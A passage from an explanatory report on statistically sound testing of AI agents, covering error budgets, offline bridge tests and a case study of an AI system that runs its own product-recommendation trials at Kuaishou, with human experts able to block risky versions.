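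The limit applies only if the measure and the mix of cases stay the same throughout, so it no longer applies if a new refund policy changes what customers ask for. All of the candidate and bridge tests must also share one error budget, and even then the limit holds with only 95% probability. The trusted scoring procedure must measure what the company cares about, and the limit does not cover measures that nobody chose to protect.

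Bridge tests need large samples because their margins are small. If a bridge test is the tenth test in the budget and the measure is near 80%, a live comparison with a one-point margin needs about 74,000 customers per arm, or most of the customer base. An offline test needs far fewer observations because both versions can answer the same stored requests. If the versions differ on 5% of the requests, about 11,500 requests are enough. The company should therefore replace the reference rarely and run the bridge tests offline.

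### Repeated live rounds at Kuaishou

*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that runs its own live trials at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that also sells goods. The system proposes a change to the product recommendation software, reads the trial results and designs the next version. Each round uses 10% of traffic, with a baseline group of the same size. Comparing each round with a baseline instead of the previous round stops small losses from adding up, provided the baseline doesn't change.

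The system ran five rounds in eight days. The main measure was the value of goods sold.

| Version | Change in sales | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +1.1% | −3.4% to 5.6% |
| Round 2 | +2.6% | 0.2% to 4.9% |
| Round 3 | +2.9% | 0.4% to 5.4% |
| Round 4 | +3.3% | 1.4% to 5.1% |
| Round 5 | +4.8% | 2.4% to 7.3% |
| Human experts' final version | +2.7% | −0.2% to 5.6% |

If these are 95% intervals, the gain in round 5 is almost four standard errors, so it is still convincing after a correction for five attempts. The size of the gain is less certain, because Jiang, Xia and colleagues highlight the largest of the five results. The data don't show that round 5 beat round 4 or the experts' version, since each difference is only about one standard error. The experts took 14 days and ten rounds, so the system was faster.

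All four protected measures, including viewing time and orders across the whole platform, rose slightly in round 5. None of the rises is clearly different from zero, but Lonkar's rule doesn't require a gain on these measures. The intervals exclude losses larger than about 0.4%, so the version would pass with a margin of 0.5%. The round 2 version would fail at that margin because its interval for sales in live broadcasts extends to a loss of 2.5%.

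Between rounds, the system ranks versions by a score that adds up the gains on the main measures and subtracts a penalty for losses on protected ones. Gains on protected measures add nothing to the score, so they can't offset a loss elsewhere, as they can in CARE's score. But a large enough rise in sales can still outweigh a loss on a protected measure, unless a separate hard limit prevents it.

Each round lasted only one or two days, but a reliable measurement takes a full week. A company that works this way should use the quick rounds to find a promising version, then freeze it and run a longer trial on new users. The longer trial would also estimate the gain without the inflation caused by selection.

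At Kuaishou, human experts can block a version that threatens the system, but they don't judge its benefits. That check may be enough for product recommendations, which the company can change back within minutes. For an agent that pays refunds, a person should approve each release, as one does at Keeta.
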